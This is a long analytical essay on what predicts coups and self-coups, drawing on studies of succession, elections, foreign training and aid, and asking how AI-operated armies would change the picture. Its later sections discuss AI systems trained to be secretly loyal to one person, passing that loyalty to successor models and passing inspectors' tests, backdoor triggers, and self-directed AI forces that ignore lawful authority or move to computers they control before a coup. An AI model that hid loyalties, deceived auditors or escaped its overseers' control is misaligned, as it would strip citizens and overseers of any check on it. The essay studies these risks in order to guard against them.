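The same sorting can look like a coup trap, but researchers may be able to use the model to detect it. If the worst price a ruler has survived is 20, he must be talented, and his risk is 10 per cent whether he has ruled for two years or ten. If the worst price was 50, any ruler would have survived it, so his risk is still 25 per cent however long he has lasted. Gallego and Pitchik prove that, in general, time in office doesn't affect the risk once the worst shock is known. A researcher could therefore control for the worst slump each ruler has survived. If the risk still fell with tenure, consolidation would be the more likely explanation.

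Rulers seem to differ from the start in their risk of being ousted. *The rise predicts the fall* (2018), a study of non-democratic leaders, finds that those who showed strength in taking power are much less likely to be ousted than those who took office through a normal succession or a reshuffle of the elite. Figures in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* seem to conflict with this. Of leaders who entered office irregularly between 1945 and 2015, 51 per cent also left irregularly, against 14.5 per cent of those who entered by regular means. But these figures include democracies, whose leaders mostly enter and leave by the rules. They also count exits over a whole career, so a ruler who lasts twenty years has more time to be overthrown than one who lasts four.

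### Elections as triggers

*Cues to Coup Plotters* (Wig and Rød, 2016) reports that a large proportion of coup attempts in autocracies come soon after elections. Its statistical analysis of many countries supports the view that the danger comes from results that expose the incumbent as weak. A low vote share or a strong opposition reaction suggests that a revolution might succeed. As in Dorsch and Maarek's model, members of the regime then remove the ruler to prevent one, either as a concession to the opposition or to make harsher repression possible.

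*From Ballot-Boxes to Barracks* (2019) argues instead that plotters use election results to judge whether they could remove the incumbent without provoking unrest. In the earlier formula, a bad result for the incumbent then raises the plotters' chance of success, whereas fear of revolution makes the status quo worse for them. The two accounts' predictions differ when an unpopular president does badly but the opposition is too disorganised to threaten him. Plotters looking for an opportunity should still act, while those who fear a revolution should wait.

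*Elections in autocracies* describes the wider evidence as strikingly mixed, since many studies find that elections help dictators survive. Elections can win over rivals and show the ruler where his support is weak. They could therefore raise the risk of a coup for a few months and still lower it over several years. Suppose a dictatorship without elections has a 0.5 per cent risk of a coup each month, and that holding an election every five years would raise the risk to 1.5 per cent for the three months after the vote and lower it to 0.3 per cent for the other 57. A coup would then be five times as likely in a month soon after a vote as in any other month, but the expected number of coups over the five years would fall from 0.30 to 0.22.

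Guinea-Bissau shows why the exact window around an election matters. The country voted on 23 November 2025. Three days later, the day before the results were due, soldiers announced that they had taken power, according to PBS's *Guinea-Bissau soldiers say they have seized power days after national elections*. In 2012, soldiers had seized power between two rounds of a presidential election that the ruling party expected to win (Associated Press, 2025). Researchers could class both as coups shortly after a vote, but neither was a response to a final result. The planners may have wanted to prevent one. The opposition alleges that in 2025 they included the president himself.

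### Naming an heir

An autocrat who names no heir gives his supporters little reason to stay loyal as he ages, because nobody can assure them that the next ruler will reward them. Some may join a coup early, since others can rally around whoever seizes power first. Naming an heir reassures supporters, but the heir gains from the ruler's death and has the status to attract allies.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, eases both problems because a son is young enough to wait and still rule for many years. Suppose a king is 45 and everyone in his family lives to 65. His son is 23 and can expect to rule for 22 years if he waits, or for 42 if he overthrows his father now. If he would lose everything in a failed coup, he should attempt one only if his chance of success is above 22/42, or 52 per cent. A brother aged 35 could expect to rule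 for 10 years if he waited and 30 if he took the throne now, so he would need a chance of success above only 33 per cent.

Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, tested the argument on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war, so their definition covers more than coups.

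| | Eldest son inherits | Elite elects the monarch | Next brother inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Depositions per 100 years of rule | 0.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

With controls for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, primogeniture cut the hazard of deposition by 63 per cent compared with election. When Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state only with itself, the cut was 66 or 79 per cent, depending on how they coded depositions. These estimates in effect rely on the 12 states that changed their succession rule. In the same comparisons, monarchs were at least two and a half times as likely to lose the throne when brothers inherited as when the elite elected the king.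 Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that an heir close to the monarch's age is more dangerous than having no clear heir. This conclusion is less secure than the one about primogeniture, because it rests on few monarchs and the difference isn't always significant in comparisons between states.

Kings may have adopted primogeniture when they were already strong, and comparing a state with itself over time doesn't rule this out. The coding also somewhat favours primogeniture, because Kokkonen and Sundell counted a new succession law only if someone then inherited under it and survived his first year. If a king adopted primogeniture and rebels overthrew his son within months, the data would record the overthrow under the old system. A later study, *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (2020), avoids part of the problem by using monarchs' natural deaths. Across 28 states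 and 800 years, successions substantially raised the risk of civil war, but much less under hereditary arrangements such as primogeniture.

Adult male relatives could protect a king as well as threaten him. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Blood Is Thicker than Water* that men in the family mainly reduced the threat from outsiders, while women reduced the threat from both outsiders and relatives.

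The modern evidence points the same way but is thin. Of nine absolute monarchies with rulers who took the throne since 1900, Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco practise primogeniture, and none of their monarchs in that period has been deposed. Each of the other six has deposed at least one. In dictatorships more generally, Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, find that formal succession rules protect rulers from coup attempts. Insiders who stand to gain by waiting are less willing to plot, which makes it harder for the remaining plotters to organise. As with the kings, the pattern may instead arise because secure rulers are more willing to accept such rules. The protection may also depend on who is plotting, since a place in the line of succession is worth little to a colonel who wants to abolish the regime. Kim and Sudduth, in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, make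 this argument about political institutions in general.

### What a date would change for AI forces

A scheduled election or handover can change officers' career prospects, what they all know about the ruler's strength, and who may lawfully give them orders. All of these would still matter in an automated force commanded by officers. For example, a general who expected the next president to dismiss him would still have a reason to attempt a coup before the inauguration.

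In an obedient AI force, the few officials and engineers who could redirect the systems would have the same reason, since they would probably lose access when they left their jobs. A self-directed AI force would be in a position more like the heir's. An AI commander that doesn't age and expects to keep running could wait decades, even if it wanted power. But it would gain nothing by waiting if a candidate had promised to replace it in January.

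Election results, like protests, would still show those people how much public resistance to expect. Self-directed AI commanders that already monitored the country's communications might learn little new from a vote.

A transfer of lawful authority would matter most in an obedient AI force. Human officers may take days to decide whether they accept a new president, but these systems would all switch allegiance at the same moment. A new ruler could then have as firm a hold over the army on his first day as an established dictator gains over many years. Coup risk might no longer fall gradually with tenure, and most of it could be concentrated around the few dates when power changed hands. A model trained on data from human armies would still assign a low risk to a ruler of twenty years on the day before a transfer. A self-directed AI force might ignore the legal transfer, just as it might ignore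 a court ruling.

### A disputed handover at noon

Suppose a president's term ends at noon on 20 January. The electoral commission has declared his challenger the winner, but the president has disputed the result in court, and the court will rule on 27 January. An obedient AI force accepts only orders that carry valid command credentials, secret codes that identify the lawful commander. At noon on 20 January, the force stops accepting the president's codes and starts accepting the challenger's.

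As in the earlier examples, holding power is worth 10 to the president, a lawful defeat 2 and a failed attempt to stay by force −8. He thinks he has a 40 per cent chance of winning in court and an even chance that the challenger, who will command the army by then, would obey the ruling. Handing over therefore leaves him a 20 per cent chance of returning and is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. Staying by force is better only if its chance of success is above 64 per cent. He might put that chance at 50 per cent with human officers, some of whom might refuse to help him, and leave. If the army consists of machines that treat him as their lawful commander until noon, he might put it at 90 per cent, but he would have to act that morning, before he loses command.

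Giving the codes to a neutral caretaker until the ruling would remove his fear that the challenger would ignore the court. Handing over would then be worth 5.2, and he would need a 73 per cent chance to prefer force, which is still below 90. Letting him keep the codes until the ruling would remove the noon deadline, but he would still command the army if he lost the case. Leaving would then be worth only 2, and a 56 per cent chance would be enough for him to stay. Limiting what he could order before noon would be a more effective safeguard, for example by requiring the legislature's approval for any deployment in the capital between the election and the ruling. That would also slow the response to a real riot, and he could try to coerce the legislators.

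The codes could instead pass only when the commission certified a final result, but then anyone who prevented certification would also prevent the handover. In Guinea-Bissau, the commission announced on 2 December that it could not publish final results because most tally sheets and electronic systems had been destroyed during the coup, according to International IDEA's *November 2025* (2025). At the end of January, DW's *Confusion, anger in post-coup Guinea-Bissau* (2026) described the country's political institutions as still in limbo. If command had been set to pass to a named caretaker at a fixed hour, destroying the records would not have kept anyone in command.

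If each unit switched to the new president at a fixed hour by its own clock, nobody could stop the handover by cutting the network, but a unit out of contact would miss a last-minute court order postponing it. If the units waited for a message instead, the court could still postpone the handover, but the outgoing president's allies could stop it by blocking the message.

If human officers commanded the automated units, they might hold the working codes, and the handover at noon would change only whom they were supposed to obey. Self-directed AI commanders might keep operating whether or not anyone's codes were valid, so the challenger could hold the correct codes and still not command the army.

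## Foreign training, aid and conditions on aid

Foreign governments train some of the officers who later stage coups. They also fund part of the budget that a new ruler takes over, and may cut off that money after a coup. They can therefore change both an army's chances of seizing power and what it would gain by doing so.

### What training adds

Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's 2012 coup, had studied English in Texas, intelligence in Arizona and infantry tactics in Georgia at US expense. In *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, Savage and Caverley (2017) examined whether he was typical by comparing records of US training with coup attempts in 189 countries between 1970 and 2009. They counted only attempts that soldiers led or backed. They focused on International Military Education and Training (IMET), an aid programme that teaches officers military skills, human rights and civilian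 control.

Countries that received IMET training in one year had a 5.3 per cent chance of such an attempt in the next, compared with 2.7 per cent for countries that received none. Eligibility alone could produce this gap. Rich countries such as Japan and Australia get no IMET training and rarely have coups. If they and similar countries made up half of the untrained group and had no such attempts, and every other country had a 5.3 per cent risk, the untrained group would average about 2.7 per cent even if training had no effect.

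The association between foreign training and coups remained after Savage and Caverley controlled for income, growth, democracy, civil war, terrorism and the time since the last coup. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the number of trainees roughly doubled the predicted risk of a coup. Savage writes in *Europe is training military forces in weak states* that, for an average country, this means a rise from 1 to 2 per cent a year.

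Savage and Caverley argue that training strengthens an army against its government in a way that other aid doesn't. A ruler who receives foreign weapons can spend the money he saves on a rival guard, but he can't take back what his officers learn from foreign training. Secure communication and small-unit planning are useful in a coup as well as in war. Training also gives officers prestige and contacts. War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* (2017) describes how Sanogo displayed a US Marine Corps badge, and how his popularity as an English teacher helped him take charge of mutinying soldiers. In Guinea in 2008, a few officers who had trained in Germany could plot discreetly in German. The statistics fit this account, because other American military aid had no significant association with coups, and training had no significant association with coup attempts that lacked military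 backing.

Training may also make a failed coup less damaging to the plotters, because a government can't easily replace a foreign-trained officer. In Thailand, US-trained officers led a failed coup in 1981. The plotters spent five weeks in jail, took part in an apology ceremony and rejoined the army. If failure were worth −2 rather than −8 to the officers in the earlier example, they would need only a 33 per cent chance of success instead of 56 per cent.

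### Whether officers learn to obey civilians

American officials have hoped for the opposite effect. The political scientists Ruby and Gibler argued in 2010 that foreign officers learn respect for civilian rule in class and from living in the United States, and that this leads to fewer coups at home. They studied only senior officers at war colleges, whereas IMET also trains junior ones. Both findings could be right if senior officers have careers to protect and junior officers come home with new skills and status.

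Savage and Caverley doubt that a fairly short course can outweigh the pressures officers face at home. The lessons may also conflict, since an officer who learns to respect both human rights and civilian authority must choose between them when his government abuses its citizens. Training is associated with more coups even in democracies, although the effect is smaller there than in other countries. If training worked mainly by teaching obedience to civilians, it should be associated with fewer coups in democracies.

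Donors also choose whom to train, which could bias the results. Savage and Caverley argue that this should work against their finding, because the United States reduces training after a coup, and a recent coup is the best predictor of another. Their argument accounts for past coups, but not for dangers that donors notice and researchers don't measure. If the United States offers a friendly government more training places as a threat to it grows, training and coup risk will rise together even if training doesn't cause coups. Savage and Caverley also matched trained countries with similar untrained ones, but they acknowledge that matching can't remove bias from unmeasured differences.

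Selection also makes cases like Sanogo's weaker evidence that training encourages coups. IMET aims to train officers with leadership potential, and almost every eligible country takes part, so some coup leaders would be graduates even if the training had no effect on them.

The question attracted new attention after US-trained officers took part in another coup in Mali in 2020. PRI (2022) reported on a dataset of 34 American training programmes between 1999 and 2016. The programmes trained more than 971,000 people, not counting the country-wide ones in Afghanistan and Iraq. The researchers looked beyond IMET and found a different pattern from the 2017 study. The doubling may therefore be specific to IMET, or to the earlier period, since the two studies overlap only from 1999 to 2009.

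In *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, Scharpf and Savage (2025) separate courses by what they teach and criticise researchers for counting only coups and missing subtler military influence. A dissertation, *Impact of Foreign Military Education and Training on Coups*, describes existing studies as reaching "diametrically opposed conclusions". The evidence gives some reason to worry about IMET but doesn't support a general claim that foreign training causes coups.

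### Aid as a prize and as a lever

Aid makes the state more valuable to whoever controls it. *Electoral Reversals*, a 2011 draft by the political scientists Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans, puts aid at about 80 per cent of Niger's operating budget. Plotters who took power there could control that money, provided the donors kept paying.

Donors can also weaken a ruler by limiting what he does with his budget. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) often requires governments that borrow from it to privatise companies and cut spending. Casper (2017), in *IMF Programs and the Risk of a Coup d'état*, argues that these reforms leave a leader with less to hand out to the elites who support him, and so raise the risk of a coup. Like officers who expect a purge, those elites might then be willing to attempt a coup with a lower chance of success. But governments usually turn to the IMF when their economies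 are already in trouble, so researchers have to separate the effect of the programme from that of the crisis.

After the Cold War, donors tried to reduce what coup leaders could gain by taking power. The Soviet Union no longer offered an alternative to Western aid, and Western governments began to demand elections soon after a coup. Marinov and Goemans (2014) found in *Coups and Democracy* that most successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers, while most later ones led to competitive elections. In a draft of the paper, which used data on 210 coups, the share followed by a competitive election within five years rose from about a quarter to about three quarters.

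Dependence on aid seems to be part of the reason. Between 1991 and 2001, going from very low to very high dependence raised the yearly chance of an election after a coup from 12 to 30 per cent. Before 1991, dependence made no clear difference. Donors also carried out their threat. Western aid fell by 20 per cent on average after the later coups and didn't change after the earlier ones.

This pressure could also prevent some coups. Suppose that holding elections would reduce the value of success for the officers in the example from 10 to 5, and that refusing them and losing the aid would reduce it to 6. They would refuse, but would now need a 71 per cent chance of success instead of 56. In *A coup for democracy?* (2014), Goemans adds that the pressure should discourage some plotters more than others. Plotters whose policies are closer than the ruler's to those of the average voter may still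 gain from an election, while more extreme plotters may prefer the current ruler to the likely winner.

The evidence for deterrence is much weaker than the evidence for elections. If the threat of losing aid prevented coups, countries that depended heavily on aid should have had fewer of them after 1991. The draft's regression shows no clear link. The effect of an increase in aid worth 10 per cent of national income could have been anything from lowering the odds of a successful coup by about a quarter to raising them by more than half. In the same regression, elected governments had far fewer coups than other governments after 1991, though not before. Donors' penalties might explain this change, but so might anything else that made elected governments more secure in the 1990s.

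Donors also have less influence when a junta can find money elsewhere or do without it. Marinov and Goemans ended their main analysis in 2001 partly because China's presence in developing countries was growing. In a discussion published by ANCL-RADC, a network of African constitutional lawyers, the constitutional scholar Adem Abebe argued that soldiers in Mali, Chad and Burkina Faso had held on to power despite foreign pressure, and that this made the 2023 coup in Niger more likely. If he is right, foreign pressure that fails in one country can encourage plotters in neighbouring countries by showing them that they could survive it too.

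Protecting rulers from coups can also harm citizens. Cho argues in a dissertation that Western pressure for multiparty elections created a moral hazard, in which rulers could use violence against their opponents during elections.

### Penalties on paper and in practice

Many regional organisations can also punish coups under democracy clauses, which let them act against a member whose elected government is overthrown. Wobig (2013) asks whether these clauses prevent coups in *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat*. Their effect is hard to test because countries that adopt them may already be less prone to coups. Gassebner and colleagues found that having democratic neighbours predicts fewer coups, and democratic neighbours probably also tend to belong to such organisations.

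The United States has a similar rule in its aid law. Congress applied it to El Salvador alone for 1985 and extended it to all countries the following year. The rule is older than the change Marinov and Goemans found, so its adoption can't explain that change, although stricter enforcement might. *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the current version, which bars most aid to a government after a military coup or decree removes a "duly elected" leader. The law doesn't define "duly elected" or set a deadline for officials to decide whether a coup has taken place. Since 2023 it has allowed a waiver.

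The Congressional Research Service lists Honduras among the countries where the executive branch has applied the restriction. Soldiers there removed President Manuel Zelaya in 2009. The interim government withstood the pressure until elections that November, and over the next two years most other governments recognised the winner, Porfirio Lobo. The penalties didn't restore Zelaya, though they may have discouraged plotters elsewhere.

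In July 2013, the Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, the elected president. Two of the generals responsible, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi and Sedki Sobhy, had studied at the US Army War College. The Obama administration avoided the legal restriction on aid after a coup by declining to say whether this was one. The Congressional Research Service now lists Egypt among the countries whose aid is partly exempt from the restriction. Officers in countries that Washington considers strategically important therefore have less reason to fear the law.

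### When capability arrives as software

An army could also gain skills by buying AI systems from a company or a foreign government. Savage and Caverley's explanation for the effect of foreign training depends on officers keeping the skills they learn, but a ruler can withdraw access to software or give the same software to his palace guard. Software that every unit uses also gives no officer a rare credential or a private way to discuss a plot. It might, however, give good planning advice to any officer with access, including many whom no foreign college would have chosen. The number of officers trained abroad would be a poor measure of these effects.

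What the supplier can do after delivery would matter more. A supplier might hand over an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for the army to run on its own computers. It could then no more recall the system than a war college can recall its graduates' knowledge, although someone might have built a hidden loyalty into it. Other arrangements would leave the army dependent on the supplier:

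| What the force still needs | When a cut-off would matter | Main effect on plotters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | None |
| Updates and spare parts | After weeks or months | Success is worth less |
| The supplier's data centres | Within minutes | Success is less likely |
| A licence that the supplier renews | When the licence expires | Depends on whether it expires during the coup |

Withholding updates, like withholding aid, would punish a new ruler after he had taken power. Marinov and Goemans noted in their draft that outsiders have little influence over a coup itself, because it happens too fast. But a supplier whose data centres ran the army's systems could intervene while the coup was under way.

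Recent disputes over military use of commercial technology suggest suppliers may be slow to act. In August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services about seven weeks later. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its service might learn about a coup from the news, and a response that took seven weeks would be too late to stop it.

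Customers can also punish a supplier or replace it. In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic, an American AI company, allow the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours, but Trump's order gave the department six months to phase out Anthropic's products. A customer with several possible suppliers may be able to replace any of them within a few months, but it could still be unable to replace one during a coup that lasts an afternoon.

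### A check and a motive

In an automated force commanded by officers, a supplier could deter a coup by threatening to disable the plotters' machines. Suppose officers have a 70 per cent chance of success with their machines working and a 10 per cent chance without them. If they think there is an even chance that the supplier will act in time, their overall chance is 40 per cent, below the 56 per cent they need. But the supplier would help the plotters if it instead disabled the units defending the government.

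Dependence could also give officers a new motive. Savage and Caverley cite work by Clayton Thyne suggesting that American hostility towards a government can encourage its army to intervene in order to protect its own relationship with the United States. Officers might do the same if their president quarrelled with the company or country that kept their machines running. The people who control the supplier would have motives too, which might include keeping a contract, avoiding a scandal or obeying an order from their own government to favour one side.

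If a supplier could change whose orders an obedient AI force accepted, it could install a new ruler, and so could anyone able to coerce its engineers. A supplier that could only suspend the systems would be less dangerous, but a suspension could still decide the outcome of a coup if the police or another armed group were ready to act.

A self-directed AI force running in the supplier's data centres would have a reason to stay on good terms with the supplier, or to move to computers it controlled before attempting a coup. Its dependence on the supplier would restrain it only until it could run elsewhere.

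A supplier's power to cut off an AI-operated force can therefore stop a coup, but it also creates a new motive for one, because it gives the people who control it a stake in who rules. It would be most useful as a check if the supplier could act within minutes, could not redirect the force, and did not answer to anyone who would gain from the coup. A government that buys from a domestic company may be able to coerce it, while one that buys abroad gives a foreign government influence over its army. To judge the risk, a forecaster would need to know how long the force could operate after a cut-off and who could order one, but existing data on military aid don't include either.

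## Self-coups and the military's acquiescence

A government that can coerce the company behind its army's machines could use them to stay in power illegally. Most coup data would not record this, because they cover only attempts to remove the sitting executive. Listing self-coups separately makes sense for researchers who study threats to presidents, but it can produce odd results. In April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress with the army's help. That November, a group of officers tried and failed to remove him and restore the constitution. Powell and Thyne's definition covers the officers' attempt but not Fujimori's closure of Congress.

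Leaving out self-coups matters most when people use the number of coups to measure how safe a constitution is. Military coups ended over 61 per cent of the democracies that broke down between 1789 and 2008, according to Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?* But the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright write in Asia Times that self-coups have been the leading cause of democratic breakdown since the fall of the Soviet Union. The drop in coups since then therefore exaggerates how much safer democracies have become. Data without self-coups also make anything that increases soldiers' obedience look safer than it is, because they reflect the coups it prevents but not the self-coups it makes easier.

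### Counting self-coups

Researchers who record self-coups disagree about which cases to include. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze 2022) starts from the Cline Center's data and covers chief executives who illegally coerced another branch of government. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024) includes only leaders who refuse to hand over power when the law requires it, which excludes mid-term power grabs. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) combines eight datasets with original research on rapid, illegal power grabs. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup 2023) also includes gradual ones, such as Viktor Orbán's expansion of power in Hungary.

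| Dataset | What it covers | Period | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Coercion of another branch, under any regime | 1951–2021 | 31 |
| Asia Times | Self-coups by elected leaders | 1945–2024 | 46 |
| Zhu | Leaders who overstay | 1945–2024 | 110 |
| Goldsmith | Rapid, illegal power grabs | 1950–2022 | 147 |
| Baturo and Tolstrup | Rapid and gradual expansions of power | 1918–2019 | 495 |

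Ordinary coups succeed about half the time, and self-coups seem to succeed much more often. In Zhu's data, 87 of 110 attempts succeeded (79 per cent), and Chin and Wright put the figure for elected leaders above 80 per cent. Pion-Berlin and colleagues found a similar rate in dictatorships (18 of 21), but in democracies only four of nine attempts succeeded. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for democracies runs from about 14 to 79 per cent, so chance could explain much of the difference. Chin and Wright also count interference in elections and attacks on opposition parties as self-coups, and these may be easier to get away with than closing a parliament.

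Success rates may also be high because a president can ask his generals in private whether they would back him and drop the idea if they refuse. No dataset would record that as an attempt. A colonel who sounds out his colleagues about a coup runs a much greater risk, since any of them could report him.

There is less evidence on what predicts self-coups than on what predicts ordinary coups. Pion-Berlin and colleagues cite the political scientist Gretchen Helmke, who argues that self-coups become more likely when the stakes are high and a president whose party is in the minority can't reach a deal with the legislature. She says presidents hold back when they expect the courts or the legislature to punish them. Pion-Berlin and colleagues object that she leaves out the army, which can make such punishment meaningless, and conclude from their own cases that military backing separates successful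 self-coups from failed ones.

A third of the self-coup attempts by elected leaders took place in the past decade. Chin and Wright suspect that democracies have become less willing to punish coup leaders, though they say the question needs more research. Zhu argues that overstaying is more rewarding, since leaders who overstay tend to last longer than leaders who take power in a coup. Foreign aid may also have a different effect after self-coups. Marinov and Goemans linked dependence on aid to elections after coups, whereas Goldsmith's illustrative analysis links aid to fewer competitive elections after self-coups.

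Most of these predictors concern the president and his rivals. A president who couldn't get his budget through a hostile legislature would have the same motive for a self-coup whether he commanded soldiers or machines. But automation could change his chance of success, which depends on how the army responds.

### Four presidents and their armies

Fujimori faced a Congress that his party didn't control. On 5 April 1992 he announced on television that he was dissolving it and reorganising the courts. The African Mirror's *What is a self-coup?* notes that the military supported him. The heads of the armed forces did so publicly, and troops with tanks surrounded the Congress building. Polls at the time found that most Peruvians approved. No armed body sided with the legislators, so Congress stayed shut. Under foreign pressure, Fujimori held elections for a new Congress that November, and he governed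 until 2000.

President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala tried to copy Fujimori in May 1993. He suspended much of the constitution and dissolved Congress and the Supreme Court. The army command went along at first. Then the Constitutional Court declared his decree illegal, business leaders and citizens' groups turned against him, and foreign governments threatened sanctions. The army, whose officers were divided, withdrew its support, and Serrano was out of office within about a week. Guatemala's army had a long record of coups, and the Belfer Center's *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* argues that armies with a political past, including Guatemala's, have been less reluctant to refuse a president.

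In Tunisia, President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament on 25 July 2021, citing an emergency article of the constitution. Soldiers blocked the gates of parliament and turned away its speaker, while crowds celebrated in the streets. Tunisia had never set up the constitutional court that could have ruled on his claim. Saied later took control of the judiciary, and he was still in power more than three years after the self-coup, as Asia Times notes.

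President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. According to Kyunghyun Ro, Aurel Croissant and David Kuehn in GIGA Focus Asia (2025), Yoon had given key security posts to alumni of his high school, and commanders had met secretly during the year with his defence minister and occasionally with Yoon. Special forces were to seize the National Assembly and the election commission's offices. Military intelligence units had orders to arrest opposition legislators and confiscate election data.

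The troops took the election commission's buildings. They reached the Assembly late, and civilians physically kept them out of the main hall. Some soldiers refused orders or deliberately stalled, but significant parts of the deployed units complied. The delay let 190 legislators into the building, and just after 1 a.m. they voted unanimously to demand an end to martial law, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. Eighteen of the legislators belonged to Yoon's party. At about 4.30 a.m. Yoon said he would rescind the order, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office.

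The cases broadly fit the view that military backing decides the outcome, but in Seoul, Yoon had the commanders he needed and still lost. The view can be made to fit by treating the soldiers' stalling as a withdrawal of the army's backing, but it can't be tested if backing is inferred from the result. GIGA Focus Asia credits the opposition and the public, and suggests that a less amateurish attempt might have worked. Both explanations depend on the soldiers' unwillingness to shoot civilians, who could block them only as long as it lasted.

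### Why armies go along

Soldiers can take part in a self-coup by carrying out their everyday duties, because the order comes from their commander-in-chief through the normal chain of command, usually with a legal justification. A lieutenant whose unit has to guard a parliament building may not know whether he is protecting it or closing it. The soldier who hesitates seems to be breaking the rules, whereas in a military coup the soldier who joins the plot breaks them. This is why the Belfer Center warns that deference to a civilian president, which helps to prevent military coups, can become dangerous.

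The army may also gain from a self-coup. Fujimori gave his officers wider powers against the Shining Path guerrillas. In South Korea, a retired general reportedly used his influence over promotions to recruit serving officers.

Officers can fear either choice, since they may lose their careers if they refuse and the president wins, or go to prison if they obey and he loses. They therefore try to guess who will win, which is partly why public opinion matters. In Tunis, the crowds gave officers reason to think that obeying Saied was safe. In Seoul, soldiers could see that obeying might mean hurting civilians and later standing trial for it. Chin and Wright observe that soldiers can get nervous and defect when masses of people oppose a self-coup.

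A divided army may wait, because taking a side could mean fighting its own members. Croissant and Kuehn's *Autocratization and the Military* distinguishes accomplices from bystanders, who watch while others dismantle democracy. A bystander army can be enough for a president who has the police on his side. Outright refusal is more damaging, and Grewal's *Explaining Military Behavior During Self-Coups* finds that it often makes the attempt fail.

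Of all these reasons, only legality would clearly apply to an obedient AI force. Even division would be unlikely if its systems were identical.

### The argument that AI could replace cooperation

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group or even one person could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They use "coup" to include seizures of power by heads of state, military officers and heads of AI companies.

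They begin with the claim that even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. A simple calculation shows how much protection this can give. Suppose that a self-coup needs 20 officers to pass on orders, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

In practice officers watch each other, so refusals tend to come together, and a self-coup may survive one or two of them.

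Davidson and colleagues then argue that AI systems could replace these people. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to do everything a soldier does. They acknowledge that such systems are far beyond the AI of 2025, but think they are plausible within five or ten years. Governments could have a strong reason to use them, because an army that refused to automate might lose to an automated one.

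The argument also requires that the replacements be loyal to one person, and a ruler could try to arrange this openly. A head of state is often the legal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military AI obey him would sound reasonable, especially in a war. Davidson and colleagues describe a force whose designers train it to follow both the law and the president, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict. It might then obey some of his illegal orders, even though nobody intended to build a private army.

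AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. In one scenario, the head of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with AI systems that obey him. He tells them to build the next generation so that it appears to serve its users but actually serves him. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, some of which the army adopts. The army's inspectors might not detect this loyalty, because the systems would try to pass their tests and the company might be the only organization with the expertise to examine them.

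There is some evidence that hidden aims are technically possible. Researchers have trained AI models to conceal a behaviour until a trigger appears. But Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. They also cite an experiment in which auditors looked for an objective hidden in a model. Auditors who could inspect the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. This suggests that detection depends heavily on how much access the company allows, so an army that buys a system without its training data would be less able to find a hidden aim.

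Someone with exclusive access to the most advanced AI might not need loyal systems, because they could hack the army's machines. Together, these routes are good reason to think an AI-enabled self-coup is possible, but they are little help in estimating how likely one is. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt one.

### Slow automation, rival institutions and refusal

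Davidson and colleagues argue that a plotter needs only part of the army, so automation could help one even if armies automate slowly and keep people in many posts. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. If machines replaced 17 of the 20 officers in the earlier example, the chance that nobody refused would rise from 12 to 73 per cent, so an incomplete transition could create most of the added risk.

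But those small forces won because the rest of the army did not intervene. In a partly automated army, the human units might resist, particularly if the machines had fired on civilians. Davidson and colleagues answer that a head of state could order other automated units to stay out of the way. That would work only if those units accepted his orders. This reply is most convincing where the automated units are close to the capital and the human ones are far from it.

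Courts, legislatures and rival AI companies might also stop a would-be ruler. Davidson and colleagues accept this, and most of their proposals aim to strengthen these checks. They want governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and auditors and legislators to have access to advanced systems of their own. They also think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even imperfect obstacles could prevent attempts.

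They seem too confident in contracts. They say that governments can't change a supplier's terms of service on their own, but the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department showed that a government can look for another supplier. Courts and legislatures have a deeper problem because they depend on the army to enforce their decisions. The ruling of Guatemala's Constitutional Court against Serrano mattered because the army eventually acted on it, and an army of machines that obeyed only the president would not act on such a ruling.

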